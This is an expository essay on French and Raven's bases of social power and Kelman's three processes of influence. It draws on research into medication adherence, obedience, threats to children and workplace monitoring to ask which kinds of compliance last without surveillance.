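# French and Raven's bases of social power and the quality of compliance they produce

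## What French and Raven meant by power

The bases of social power are the sources that give a person, group or institution the ability to change what another person does or believes. A supervisor on a building site may get a worker to put on a helmet by threatening a fine or offering a bonus. She may also succeed because her post entitles her to give the order, because the worker admires her, or because she clearly knows more than he does about the danger of falling objects. In *The Bases of Social Power*, French and Raven (1959) named these five sources coercive, reward, legitimate, referent and expert power, and Raven later added information as a sixth. They sorted power this way to compare the changes each source produces, especially which ones last when nobody is watching.

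John French and Bertram Raven had worked together at the University of Michigan, and their essay came out as a chapter in *Studies in Social Power*, a book by members of the same research centre. Its editor, Cartwright (1959), complained that social psychologists had gone "soft" on power. They studied pecking orders among chickens and dominance among children, and left the harder questions to political scientists and economists. They also did not agree on what the word meant, and Cartwright admitted that no two investigations in his own book used precisely the same definition.

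French and Raven took their terms from Kurt Lewin, a psychologist who described behavior as the outcome of forces that push and pull on a person, so their definition of power resembles one from mechanics. It involves two parties, an influencer who exerts power and a target whose conduct or belief may change. They look at the relation from the target's side, so a threat has force because the target expects punishment, whatever the influencer intends.

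### Power, influence and control

Change comes first in their scheme. A target's conduct, opinions, goals and values are each in some state at a given moment, and the amount of change is the difference between the state before and the state after. Influence is the net force toward a change that arises from something the influencer does. That something can be very slight. A policeman who merely stands on a corner influences a speeding motorist. But any act that pushes a target one way may also provoke resistance, and French and Raven subtract the resistance from the push. Power is then the most influence that the influencer could exert:

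power = the largest value, over all acts open to the influencer, of (force toward the change − resistance that the same act provokes)

Suppose a polite reminder pushes the worker toward his helmet with a force of 6 and provokes a resistance of 1, while a shouted threat pushes with a force of 9 and provokes a resistance of 5. The net force is 5 for the reminder and 4 for the threat. If those are her only options, the supervisor's power over this behavior is 5, and she uses only 4 of it when she shouts. French and Raven borrow terms from physics to describe this relation, calling power potential influence and influence kinetic power. If an act provokes more resistance than the force it exerts, it drives the target the other way, which they call negative influence.

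Power in this sense is always over a particular matter. A supervisor may have great power over what a worker wears but almost none over what the worker thinks of safety rules. French and Raven also reserve the word for relations that last a while, since a power that came and went with every stimulus would be useless for describing a group.

French and Raven use "resistance" only for reluctance that the influencer's own act causes, as when the worker resents the way the supervisor gives the order. If he also finds the helmet hot, they call that "opposition", because it would exist even if she had never spoken. Opposition does not reduce her power, but it may well determine whether he wears the helmet. An influencer can therefore exert strong influence and still fail to control the target if opposing forces, such as the heat or his workmates' mockery, are stronger.

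Many of their contemporaries did not make this distinction. Cartwright collected several rival definitions, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell's, "the production of intended effects", and the political scientist Robert Dahl's, the extent to which A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Cartwright read both as definitions of control. Lewin had defined power as a ratio, the greatest force the influencer can exert divided by the greatest resistance the target can offer. Cartwright's definition, like French and Raven's, is a difference, and it counts only the resistance that the influencer's own act provokes.

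This definition is precise, but it relies on psychological forces, which nobody can observe. An observer can see only whether the helmet is on, and for how long. French and Raven concede that a change in the target measures the influencer's influence only after an observer has ruled out every other force at work.

### Conduct, belief and dependent change

A worker who wears a helmet may or may not believe in wearing one. In his doctoral research at Yale, Herbert Kelman, another social psychologist, studied how far conduct and belief can differ. In *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction*, Kelman (1953) had seventh-grade classes in New Haven listen to a talk that went against most pupils' taste in comic books, then write essays giving their own views. Some classes heard that everyone who agreed with the speaker would get a reward, others that only a few would. Questionnaires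 before the talk and about a week after it measured the pupils' attitudes. Kelman's later retrospective, *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006), reports that the essays conformed most when the reward was certain, but attitudes shifted most when it was not.

French and Raven knew of several such pairs of terms (public and private attitudes, overt and covert behavior) and thought that all of them pointed to a single matter of degree. They asked how far the new state depends on the influencer. Dependent change is change that lasts only while the target's relation to the influencer supports it. To measure it, one would remove every trace of the influencer from the target's world and see how far the target slides back:

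degree of dependence = state after the influence − state after the influencer's removal

French and Raven illustrate the measure with three imaginary factory workers who each make 100 pieces a day. Their supervisor orders an increase, and all three go up to 115. Then the supervisor goes away for a week. Worker A drops back to 100, so his whole increase depended on the supervisor. B and C drop to 110, so 5 of the 15 extra pieces each man made depended on the supervisor. When the supervisor returns, B and C go back up to 115 without being told to. A month later the supervisor leaves again. B falls to 110 as before, but C stays at 115 because he now feels obliged to carry out the order of a legitimate superior.

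C's output does not change when the supervisor leaves for a week, yet French and Raven describe it as highly dependent on her. Surveillance, the influencer's ability to observe whether the target complies, is only one of the things on which a change can depend. B's last 5 pieces depend on it, but C works out of a sense of duty toward a particular person in a particular post, and he knows that she is still his supervisor even when she cannot see his bench.

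### What they predicted

French and Raven's best-known prediction is that change through coercion or reward depends on surveillance, while change through the other bases does not. They define the strength of a threat as the unpleasantness of the punishment multiplied by how much obedience lowers the target's probability of being punished. Suppose the worker faces a $100 fine, whose unpleasantness counts as 100. With the supervisor on site, he puts his chance of paying it at 80 percent if he goes bareheaded and at zero if he wears the helmet, so the threat has a strength of 80. When she drives off, his chance of being fined for going bareheaded falls to perhaps 5 percent, and the strength of the threat falls to 5. A bonus works in the same way. Its influence depends on how much compliance raises the worker's chance of getting it, and compliance makes less difference when nobody can tell who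 complied.

French and Raven wrote that, for legitimate, referent and expert power, the level of surveillance has no effect on how dependent the change is. They still expected such change to be dependent, usually and at least at first, like C's extra pieces.

French and Raven also predicted how coercion and reward affect the relationship between influencer and target. Coercion provokes strong resistance and makes the target like the influencer less, while reward provokes little resistance and makes the target like the influencer more. A threat also gives the target a reason to leave the situation, so an influencer who relies on threats has to prevent escape. Otherwise, a worker threatened with a fine for not wearing a helmet will find a part of the site that nobody inspects. The target also comes to dislike the required conduct, in this case wearing the helmet. These effects are weaker when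 the target accepts the influencer's right to punish. A fine under a site rule that the worker thinks fair should provoke less resentment than one the supervisor makes up on the spot.

French and Raven allowed for exceptions. An influencer who keeps giving real rewards becomes more attractive to the target, who may then change in ways that no longer depend on the reward. Even coercion can have lasting side effects. They mention brainwashing, in which a prisoner comes to identify with his captors and adopts their ideology.

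French and Raven offered all of this as hypotheses, most of which nobody had yet tested systematically. Part of the surveillance prediction is nearly true by definition. If coercive power means that the target complies to escape the influencer's punishment, then a target who is certain he won't be found out loses that reason to comply. The claim that surveillance makes no difference to the other bases could more easily turn out to be false. An experiment can test either claim cleanly only if it isolates one base, but French and Raven thought that power rarely rests on one alone. If a worker fears the fine, respects the supervisor and has read about skull fractures, his behavior after the supervisor leaves won't clearly show the effect of any one base.

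### Kelman's three processes

Kelman was working on the same question in the same years, and French and Raven cite a paper he presented in 1956. He had begun with two categories, public conformity and private acceptance, but grew dissatisfied with them after looking at religious converts, people who had gone through "thought reform", and patients in psychotherapy. These people had done much more than conform outwardly, since their underlying beliefs had changed. But the new beliefs still depended heavily on outside support, and the converts had not worked them into their own values. Kelman therefore distinguished three processes by which a person accepts influence.

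He called one of them compliance, using the word more narrowly than its everyday sense of doing what is asked, so "surface compliance" is a clearer name. The target goes along to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. The influencer has power by controlling things the target wants, and the target behaves this way only when the influencer can observe the behavior, directly or indirectly.

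In identification, the target accepts influence to be like the influencer, to stay close to them, or to fill a role that the relationship gives him. The influencer's power comes from their attractiveness. The target can behave this way without being observed, but only when the relationship is on his mind. In internalization, the target accepts influence because its content fits what he already believes or values, and the influencer's power comes from their credibility. The target then tends to behave this way whenever those values are relevant, although other values may outweigh them.

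Behavior that needs no surveillance is therefore not always internalized, and identification is an example. Three workers might all wear their helmets while their supervisor stands beside them, but under Kelman's conditions we would expect their behavior to differ once she leaves, and again once someone else has her job.

| Why the worker wears the helmet | Supervisor present | Supervisor absent for the day | Successor who never mentions helmets |
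|---|---|---|---|
| Surface compliance: to avoid her fine | On | Off | Off |
| Identification: to be the sort of worker she is proud of | On | On, as long as he has her in mind | Comes off as the tie to her fades |
| Internalization: because he cares about his own safety | On | On | On, wherever he sees a danger |

A manager who inspects the site on the supervisor's day off will catch the worker who fears the fine but will see no difference between the other two. Those two will behave differently only when the supervisor leaves the job. In *Social Influence Theory*, a review of Kelman's work, Davlembayeva and Papagiannidis (2026) similarly describe employees who stay committed because they identify with a company, until they change workplace.

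Research on construction safety has a counterpart to the "absent" column. In *Exploring the Formation Mechanism of Unsafe Construction Behavior*, Liu and Li (2022) used helmet wearing as an example of a simple safety habit and modelled its training as a cycle. They assume that every worker complies during supervision, and that compliance gradually falls to some lower level after supervision stops, at which point it begins again. They expected the decline to take longer after each round, and wanted to learn how many rounds of supervision it takes to form a habit and how long each should last. A design like this measures how long compliance lasts after surveillance ends. It doesn't show whether a worker keeps his helmet on because of his foreman, for his own safety, or out of habit, which is not one of Kelman's three processes.

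An influencer would not always choose internalization. People who have internalized a standard judge for themselves whether an order serves it, so their obedience is conditional. The worker who cares about safety may take the helmet off where he sees no danger, and may refuse an order he thinks is unsafe. Kelman argued that identification is the most effective of the three for an organization intent on control, since it needs less watching than surface compliance and brings less questioning than internalization.

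The two schemes mostly correspond. Kelman's control over what the target wants covers reward and coercion, attractiveness is close to referent power, and credibility includes both expertise and trustworthiness. But the schemes differ on legitimacy, which French and Raven treat as a separate base whose effects do not vary with surveillance. For Kelman, legitimacy can work through any of his three processes. A worker who accepts the supervisor's right to give orders may still obey to avoid a penalty, out of loyalty to his role, or because the order serves values he shares. If Kelman is right, knowing that the worker thinks the helmet rule legitimate is not enough to predict whether he will wear the helmet after the supervisor has gone home.

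## The six bases of power and how each works

Raven recalled that he and French drew up their list by asking each other how various forms of influence produced change, drawing on experiments they had read about and incidents they knew of. Their theory of forces doesn't imply that there should be five bases, or six. The list is a catalog of reasons people go along with others, so it should be judged by how well it sorts real cases.

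For example, a doctor might want a truck driver with high blood pressure to take a medicine. He feels well, the tablets give him a dry cough, and he needs the doctor's signature on a medical certificate to keep his job. She could use any of the six bases to get him to take the tablets.

### Coercion and reward

Coercive power works only if the driver believes that the doctor can do something he would hate, that she would do it, and that taking the tablets will prevent it. Suppose she tells him she won't sign the certificate unless he takes them. He weighs the cough against his job and swallows the tablet, whatever he thinks of it. The doctor then has to keep the threat believable and continually check whether he complies, for instance through his refill records. Her power ends if he retires or finds a doctor who signs without asking. It weakens badly once he realizes he only needs to take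 the tablets in the two weeks before a checkup.

Psychiatrists have a power of this kind over some of their patients. In England, a community treatment order lets a patient leave hospital on conditions that often include taking medication. According to *Evaluating the effects of community treatment orders (CTOs) in England*, clinicians cannot treat the patient by force at home, but they may recall the patient to hospital for breaking the conditions. New Zealand has similar orders, and in *Impact of diagnosis on outcomes for compulsory treatment orders in New Zealand*, Beaglehole, Newton-Howes and colleagues (2022) studied the records of all 14,726 people on them between 2009 and 2018. Patients received more of every kind of psychiatric medication while an order was in force. Among those with psychotic disorders, the rate for long-acting antipsychotic injections was 2.85 times as high on an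 order as off it.

Fear of the hospital probably explains only part of that difference. Clinicians tend to use orders when patients are most ill, and patients on orders also saw community staff at least twice as often. The orders seem to cause the resentment that French and Raven expected from coercion. In *Exploring mental health clients' current medication knowledge, beliefs and experience*, a South Australian study, patients on orders felt disrespected, and one complained of having to do "as you're told like a child".

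Reward power involves the same kind of calculation. The driver must believe that the doctor controls something he wants and will give it to him if he takes the tablets. If her clinic pays $20 a month to patients who take them, he weighs the cough against the money. She has to keep paying, and she still has to check, since he could flush the tablets and collect the $20 anyway. Her power ends when the budget runs out or when he no longer cares about the $20.

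Priebe, Bremner and Pavlickova (2016), in *Discontinuing financial incentives for adherence to antipsychotic depot medication*, followed up a trial that paid patients to accept their injections. The 141 patients had psychotic or bipolar disorders and had been getting no more than 75 percent of their prescribed injections. Adherence was easy to check because someone has to give each injection. Some clinical teams offered £15 per injection for a year, and their patients went from receiving 69 percent of prescribed injections to 85 percent, while patients without the offer went from 67 to 71 percent. Within six months of the last payment, the paid group was back at about 70 percent. But in the Money for Medication trial, described in *The effect of financial incentives on patients' motivation for treatment*, patients who had been paid still took more of their medication after the money stopped.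 Something other than the reward must have kept them taking it, perhaps habit or a better opinion of the drug.

### Legitimacy and identification

Legitimate power depends on the driver believing that the doctor has a right to tell him what to take and that he ought to obey. He takes the tablet because patients follow doctors' orders, and he would feel he had done something wrong if he didn't. The doctor doesn't have to watch him or pay him, but she has to remain his doctor and keep her instructions within that role. He wouldn't accept her telling him how to vote, for example. Her power ends when she retires, when she oversteps her role, or when he decides that doctors may advise him but have no right to tell him what to take.

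Referent power, the counterpart of Kelman's identification, depends on the driver admiring the doctor, or feeling that they are the same sort of person, and wanting to stay that way. Perhaps she grew up on his street and mentions that she takes the same tablet every morning, so taking his makes him a little more like her. She may never ask him to do anything, and may not know she has this power. It lasts as long as he admires her and has her in mind, and it could end abruptly if he learned that she had quit the tablets because of the cough.

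Evidence on this base in medicine is thin. *Oncologist-Patient Concordance and Treatment Adherence in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia* compared 443 leukemia patients according to whether they resembled their cancer specialist. Adherence was 4.7 percentage points higher when patient and doctor were of the same gender and 5 points higher when they shared a race and ethnicity, though the second difference could have been due to chance. Sharing a doctor's gender is a poor proxy for admiring her. It might make conversation easier, which would help a doctor who relied on explanation as much as one who relied on being liked.

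### Expertise and information

The doctor has expert power only if the driver believes that she knows more than he does about blood pressure and is telling him the truth. He then relies on her judgment instead of his own. If she says he needs the tablet, he accepts that he does, even though he could not explain why. To keep this power, the doctor has to maintain her reputation for competence and honesty. A bad misdiagnosis would damage it, and so would the news that the tablet's manufacturer pays her to speak at conferences.

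*Relational Attributes Associated with Treatment Adherence*, a review of research on patients and their providers, found eleven studies in which trust in the provider was associated with better adherence. Trust also helped patients continue a medicine despite its side effects. But the few studies of what creates this trust pointed to things like friendliness, respect and taking the time to learn the patient's story. Those have little to do with knowing more than the patient, so some of what looks like expert power may be referent power.

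Credentials are less persuasive when the audience doesn't know the expert. Simmonds, Ransom and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing*, reviewed 25 studies of health claims on social media and found that experts were only marginally more persuasive than nonexperts. In one of those studies, people who watched TikTok videos about depression and suicide rated a self-described clinical psychologist in office clothes as less credible than a casually dressed speaker in a bedroom. This may be because audiences and researchers disagree about who the expert is. Simmonds and colleagues point out that people who live with an illness know things about it that professionals often don't.

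Informational power works by changing what the driver believes about the tablet. The doctor shows him his readings, explains that high blood pressure damages arteries for years before he would feel anything, and tells him how much the tablets lower the risk of a stroke. He follows the reasoning and concludes that the cough is worth putting up with. He no longer needs the doctor's influence to keep taking the tablets, and would continue even if she retired or he forgot who told him. He will stop only if he forgets the reasoning, hears a better argument against it, or finds that the cough outweighs the benefit.

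Horne, Chapman and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding Patients' Adherence-Related Beliefs about Medicines Prescribed for Long-Term Conditions*, examined a theory of adherence based on this sort of weighing, in which patients compare their need for a medicine with their concerns about it. *The influence of patients' beliefs about medicines*, a review of research on older adults, found a link between such beliefs and adherence in 15 of 18 studies. This link doesn't show where the beliefs came from. The driver may be sure he needs the tablet because he understood the explanation, or only because a doctor said so.

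### Why information came late, and how it differs from expertise

Raven dated the addition of information to his own work of 1965. He and French may have left it out at first because they defined a base of power as a feature of the relation between influencer and target, and a good argument works much the same whoever makes it. *Power*, University of Oregon course notes that set out Raven's 1993 revision of the scheme, includes a table that marks five of the six bases, all but information, as socially dependent, meaning that the influencer matters to the change. The driver would have had the same reason to take the tablet if he had found the same explanation in a leaflet at the pharmacy.

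A doctor can change what a driver does by telling him something he didn't know, so a list of the sources of influence would seem incomplete without information. Information is an unusual kind of power because sharing it uses it up. A threat to withhold the driver's certificate can work every year, but once he understands what high blood pressure does to his arteries, the doctor has no further power over him on that point. He could also pass the explanation on to every other driver at the depot.

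The two bases differ in whether people accept a conclusion because of who holds it or because of the reasons for it. Varying the source and the reasons separately can show which is at work. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) did this with 145 students at the University of Missouri in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. Each student heard a recording in favor of making seniors pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Some heard strong arguments, with statistics and data, and others heard weak ones, such as the story of a friend of the author's who had taken a similar exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Half of the students thought the recording came from a report by a high school class, and half thought it came from a national commission under a Princeton professor. The researchers also varied whether the change would affect the students, telling some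 that it might come the following year and others that it would come in ten years.

When the exam was ten years off, students agreed significantly more with the professor's commission than with the high school class. When it might come the next year, the source made no significant difference, and the quality of the arguments mattered more than it did for the distant exam. So the same recording could persuade one student through expertise and another through information, depending on whether the student had a reason to think hard about it. This suggests that the driver is more likely to examine the doctor's reasons if his job depends on the outcome, and to take her word for it if little is at stake.

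The experiment also showed how hard it is to separate expert power from informational power. Petty and colleagues asked the students to rate how qualified the speaker was, from 1 to 11. The commission's name raised the average rating from 5.7 to 6.8, while strong arguments raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. Students apparently inferred expertise from good reasons more readily than from a good title, so a doctor who explains well is also building expert power. Informational power can in turn depend on trust. The driver can see his own readings but can't check the figures on strokes, so even if the argument convinces him, he is taking some of its premises on trust.

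The difference between trusting an expert and understanding the expert's reasons matters because psychologists disagree about how long expert influence lasts. Petty and colleagues note that, in Kelman's system, expert sources produce internalization, the most durable of his three processes. In their own account, a person who agrees simply because an expert endorses something, without thinking about the arguments, has taken a shortcut. They cite an earlier review that found changes of this kind were shorter-lived and predicted later behavior less well than changes people had thought through. If they are right, a driver who merely trusts his doctor is more likely to stop following her advice than one who understands her reasons, even though French and Raven expected neither man to need watching.

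### Raven's subdivisions

Raven split most of the bases further in his 1993 revision, as the notes in *Power* record. The table shows how the doctor might use some of the resulting subtypes.

| Base | Variety | What the doctor might do |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Impersonal | Refuse to sign the certificate |
| Coercion | Personal | Let him see that she would think less of him |
| Reward | Impersonal | Pay him $20 a month |
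| Reward | Personal | Tell him how pleased she is with him |
| Legitimacy | Position | Tell him to take the tablets, as his doctor |
| Legitimacy | Reciprocity | Remind him that she saw him on her day off and ask for this in return |
| Legitimacy | Equity | Point out how much extra work his missed appointments caused, and say he owes her a proper try |
| Legitimacy | Dependence | Say that she can't bring his blood pressure down without his help |
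| Information | Direct | Explain the risk of a stroke to him |
| Information | Indirect | Mention the risk to a nurse while he is within earshot |

People with no money and no formal sanctions can still use the personal forms of reward and coercion. A doctor who can't pay her patients or withhold anything from them can still be pleased or disappointed. But her disappointment punishes only a patient who cares what she thinks, so these forms rest partly on referent power. This complicates the prediction about surveillance. The doctor can't be disappointed by something she never hears about, which suggests that personal coercion needs surveillance as much as a fine does. Yet a patient who is fond of her may imagine her disappointment when he is about to throw a tablet away, and take it with nobody watching.

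People without rank can also use legitimate power, through reciprocity, equity or dependence. Each rests on a social norm that obliges people to agree to a request, so the driver can use them on the doctor too. If he says that he can't make sense of the pharmacy's instructions and has nobody else to ask, she will probably feel obliged to help. The obligations also differ in how long they last. If he takes the tablets to return a favor, his obligation ends once he feels that he has returned it, perhaps after a month, while her position entitles her to tell him again next year.

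Raven also allowed expert and referent power to be negative. A patient may do the opposite of what a doctor says because he thinks she is acting in her own interest, or because he strongly dislikes her and wants to be nothing like her. This goes further than the negative influence in the original scheme, which a rude doctor could correct by being polite. Politeness won't help when the patient distrusts or dislikes the doctor herself, and she would do better to have someone else give the advice.

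The review of provider trust cites a study of 458 HIV-positive African Americans in which race-based distrust of doctors was associated with poorer adherence to HIV drugs. This might be negative expert power, or it might equally be a lack of positive expert power, with patients ignoring the advice without reacting against it. To tell the two apart, one would have to find patients who would have taken the drug if no doctor had recommended it. Outward refusal can also mislead, because a target may change his mind in private but refuse in public. The notes in *Power* call this "anticonformity". For example, a driver might take his tablets at home but tell the doctor that he threw them away.

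### Harsh and soft bases

Later researchers often sort the bases into two groups by how much freedom they leave the target. *Enhancing Tax Compliance through Coercive and Legitimate Power of Tax Authorities* (Hofmann, Gangl and colleagues, 2014) classes sanctions and benefits as "harsh" power, and legitimacy, information, expertise and identification as "soft" power. A tax office uses harsh power when it fines evaders or pays a bonus for an honest return, and soft power when its well-trained staff explain the rules clearly.

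Gangl, Hofmann and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of powerful authorities and trustful taxpayers*, give two reasons for classing rewards with punishments as harsh bases. Both are incentives, which probably crowd out people's existing motivation, and people tend to see both as a form of coercion. At the doctor's clinic, for example, the driver counts on his $20 after a year of payments, so a missed month can feel like a fine. With either base, he also acts on a consequence that the doctor controls and can change at will, whereas with the soft bases he acts on something he accepts, such as her right to instruct him or the truth of what she tells him.

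Grouping reward and coercion together as "harsh power" merges two bases that French and Raven expected to have opposite effects on how much the target likes the influencer. Research that measures only the combined category can't test this prediction. In one of the tax experiments by Hofmann and colleagues, the authority with high coercive power imposed severe penalties and also paid large rewards for correct filing, so it was impossible to tell whether participants were responding to the penalties or the rewards.

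Legitimacy is also hard to place. The two tax papers count it as soft, but *Power* groups it with reward and coercion, as powers that come from the structure of the situation, and contrasts these with the three that rely on the target's willingness to be influenced. Both placements are reasonable because legitimacy covers different things. A driver who thinks his doctor has the right to prescribe may feel quite free when he takes her tablets. If she appeals to fairness by reminding him of his missed appointments, she is also using legitimate power, but he probably feels cornered.

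### When one act draws on several bases

As French and Raven expected, people often have more than one reason for doing as they are told. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* describes an experiment in which an experimenter ordered 180 volunteers to give another volunteer real, mildly painful electric shocks. Seventy of those who did not deliberately disobey explained why. Thirty-one said they did it for science, 31 said one should follow orders, and 17 said the shocks did no real harm. Some gave more than one of these reasons. The 70 volunteers had followed the same order because they accepted its legitimacy, shared the experimenter's purpose, or judged the shocks harmless, and this last reason is not a base of power.

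Money clearly had an effect, although it does not appear among the three kinds of reason. In some versions of the task, volunteers earned five euro cents for each shock. They refused 25 percent of the orders to shock, compared with 45 percent among unpaid volunteers. Most of the people who obeyed throughout were paid. They may have been embarrassed to mention the money, or may not have noticed its influence. This is awkward for a theory that defines each base by what the target perceives, because the obvious way to learn what targets perceive is to ask them.

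Manipulating the situation doesn't always separate the bases either. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 versions of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe shocks. Both the experimenter's legitimacy and the distance between experimenter and volunteer affected how many volunteers went on to the highest voltage. French and Raven's prediction implies that if obedience had rested on legitimacy alone, being out of the experimenter's sight should have made no difference. But besides reducing surveillance, distance makes it harder to argue with someone or to feel embarrassed in front of them.

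Sometimes even the exact words leave the base uncertain. Suppose the doctor tells the driver, "If your blood pressure stays this high, I can't sign your certificate." He hears a threat if he thinks the decision is hers, but if he knows that the licensing rules set a limit, he hears information about the rules and perhaps a friendly warning. He may take the tablets either way, and her records would show the same compliance. But if a more easygoing doctor took over the practice, a driver who had felt threatened would have little reason to keep taking tablets that made him cough, while one who had understood the rules would know that the limit still applied, at least until his next medical.

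## Coercion and the need for surveillance

French and Raven had little evidence at first that coerced change lasts only under surveillance. In their chapter of Cartwright's book, they describe a clothes presser whom Coch and French had observed in a factory in the 1940s. As her efficiency rating rose above her group's average, the other workers began to pick on her, and her output leveled off. When she no longer worked among them, her output immediately rose higher than before. French and Raven took this to mean that she had been holding back because of her workmates.

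But the move took away more than a threat. She may have worked slowly because bullying is distracting, or because she wanted to belong. French and Raven call it coercion when a group member conforms for fear of ridicule or expulsion, and referent power when she conforms because she identifies with the group. Kelman's conditions would lead us to expect either kind of restraint to end when she left, coercion because her workmates could no longer see her output, and referent power because they were no longer on her mind. French and Raven's chapter also cites two experiments on coercion by French and his colleagues, mainly for the claim that threats provoke resistance and dislike, but it lists both as "in preparation".

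### Kelman's three questionnaires

In *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, Kelman (1958) separated the effect of being seen from the effect of having the influencer in mind. Black college freshmen each heard one of four tape-recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker came across as controlling things the students needed, another as attractive and a third as credible. The fourth, included for comparison, ranked low on all three.

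The students then gave their opinions on three questionnaires. For one, the speaker was on their minds and could find out their answers. For another, he was still on their minds but could not find out. For the last, he could not find out and they had no particular reason to think of him. In Kelman's later summary, students who had heard the speaker with control over resources showed a change of opinion only under surveillance, those who had heard the attractive speaker showed it as long as he was on their minds, and those who had heard the credible speaker showed it on all three questionnaires.

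French and Raven's theory predicts this result, and Kelman obtained it without removing anyone from the scene. But his study tests coercion only loosely. A speaker who controls resources can grant them as well as withhold them, so students may have been hoping for a reward as much as fearing a loss.

Kelman also measured opinions, which are especially easy to fake. French and Raven point out that opinions are harder for an influencer to observe than acts. A student who disagrees with a powerful speaker can easily tick the box the speaker wants while keeping his own view, then tick the other box once the speaker can no longer see the answers. By contrast, a worker who has worn a helmet under threat for a year has put it on several hundred times, and may have got used to it or stopped minding it. Kelman's experiment therefore gave the prediction a good chance of coming true.

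### Weak threats that leave a lasting change

The prediction did worse in experiments on children and toys. The textbook chapter *Changing attitudes by changing behavior* describes one in which an experimenter had children rate some toys, then forbade each child to play with an attractive one and left the room. Some children heard a harsh threat and others a mild one. None of them touched the toy. When the experimenter returned and had them rate the toys again, the children who had heard the harsh threat liked the forbidden toy significantly more than those who had heard the mild one. The mildly threatened children also liked it less than they had at the start. The study included only 22 children, all from one preschool.

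Freedman (1965), in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance*, tested whether such an effect would last. He also used a strong or mild threat to forbid children to play with a very desirable toy, then left them alone with it. Several weeks later, the children who had resisted got a second chance to play with the toy, without the threat. According to the textbook, the mild threat's effect had lasted.

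The children's obedience in an empty room doesn't refute French and Raven, because their formula for the strength of a threat uses the target's own estimate of the chance of punishment, and a small child may well think that adults find out about everything. Suppose the harsh punishment has an unpleasantness of 100 and the mild one 20, and each child puts the chance of being caught at 30 percent if he plays and at zero if he doesn't. The harsh threat then has a strength of 30 and the mild one a strength of 6. If the toy's pull is 5, either threat will keep him away from it.

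The formula explains the later session less well. Once the threat was gone, its strength was zero for both groups, so the formula predicts that the children would go back to the toy in equal numbers. French and Raven wrote that the effects of coercion "will continue to be dependent". They described brainwashing as an exception, but it is an extreme form of coercion, very different from a mild warning.

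One explanation for the difference comes from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when they know two things about themselves that don't fit together. In 1959, Festinger and Carlsmith expressed the size of this discomfort as a ratio:

dissonance = D ÷ (D + C)

A person's discomfort rises with the ratio D/(D + C), where D is the sum of everything that conflicts with what he is doing and C is the sum of everything that supports it, including threats and rewards. The ratio was devised for a person who publicly says the opposite of what he believes, but it also fits a child who stays away from a toy he likes. Suppose his liking for the toy makes D equal to 6. If a mild threat makes C equal to 2, the ratio is 6/8, or 0.75. If a harsh threat makes C equal to 18, the ratio is 6/24, or 0.25. The harshly threatened child knows why he isn't playing, so he has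 little discomfort to relieve. The mildly threatened child has a weaker reason for staying away, and can ease his discomfort by deciding that the toy wasn't very good.

According to FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, a recent review of this research, Jack Brehm, Arthur Cohen and Joel Cooper argued early on that dissonance changes attitudes only when people have a choice about what they do. A mild threat leaves more room for choice than a harsh one. The textbook instead explains the toy experiment by self-perception, the idea that people infer their attitudes from their own behavior. A child who sees himself ignoring a toy for no strong reason concludes that he doesn't like it much. On either account, the influencer gets the most lasting change from the weakest threat that still works. This is hard to achieve in practice, because a threat that is slightly too weak gets no obedience, and nobody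 knows beforehand exactly how strong it must be.

These experiments only compared mild threats with severe ones, so they can't show whether a child's compliance lasts as well after a mild threat as after an explanation or a request from someone the child admires. But they suggest that French and Raven's prediction about coercion holds better for severe threats than for mild ones.

### What punishment does at once

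Punishment often works very well at first. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* (Leijten, Gardner and colleagues, 2018) pooled 19 randomized studies in which researchers changed one thing parents did and measured how well children then obeyed. Most samples were of children aged 3 to 8. The most effective punishment observers recorded was time-out, in which the parent leaves the child alone for a few minutes in another room or a separate part of the same room.

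| What the parent did | Effect on compliance that observers recorded (d) | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-out | 1.72 | 0.89 to 2.54 | 6 |
| Reprimanding the child | 0.74 | −0.12 to 1.60 | 2 |
| Ignoring the child for a few minutes | 0.36 | 0.15 to 0.57 | 3 |
| Praising compliance | −0.27 | −2.04 to 1.50 | 5 |

The effect size d is the difference between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, and anything above 0.8 conventionally counts as large. If compliance follows a bell curve, a d of 1.72 means the average child in the time-out group complied more than about 96 percent of the children in the comparison group. In parents' reports, the effect of time-out was about half as large, at 0.84.

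The figure of 1.72 comes from six laboratory studies with 24 to 32 children each, five of them from 1981 or earlier. The true effect could be much smaller, though the interval makes an effect of zero unlikely. The interval for praise is so wide that praise could have helped a great deal or done considerable harm. Leijten and colleagues suggest that its effect may depend on how parents word it, since children can also hear praise as an attempt to control them.

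These results provide little evidence of what children do when their parents aren't there. In a typical test of compliance, a parent gives instructions and an observer records whether the child follows them, so the parent who could send the child to time-out is present. Leijten and colleagues describe 95 percent of the studies as lasting a single session. Their own list shows that five of the 19 studies had two to eight sessions, but none followed the children for more than several weeks. The researchers distinguish willing from coerced compliance, but counting obeyed instructions doesn't show which kind occurred.

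No study of spanking met their criteria, but they cite other research that links physical punishment to immediate but not longer-term compliance. This fits the idea that coerced compliance fades, but a child can also stop obeying after a few months because the punishment has become familiar, even if his parents watch him as closely as before.

Time-out may also draw on more than coercion. Leijten and colleagues suggest that it works because children need to belong and want to regain contact with their parents. If so, it resembles what Raven called personal coercion, and it would have little effect on a child who didn't care about the parent's company. Six small experiments can't show whether a child who behaves in order to stay in contact with his mother would also behave at a friend's house.

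### What watching does without a known threat

Employers have added surveillance on a large scale, often without any specific threat. Software can now count a worker's keystrokes, record calls and track how long each task takes. The usual argument for monitoring comes from agency theory, an economic account of contracts. It assumes that employees know more than their employer about how hard they are working, and will do as little as they safely can. Monitoring takes away that advantage, so it should raise output.

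*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 independent samples to test whether this happens. The samples came from experiments that switched monitoring on or off, comparisons between groups with and without it, and surveys that asked workers how much their employer monitored them. Across 32 samples with almost 9,500 people, the correlation between monitoring and performance was −0.01 (confidence interval −0.06 to 0.03), so monitored workers performed about as well as the others.

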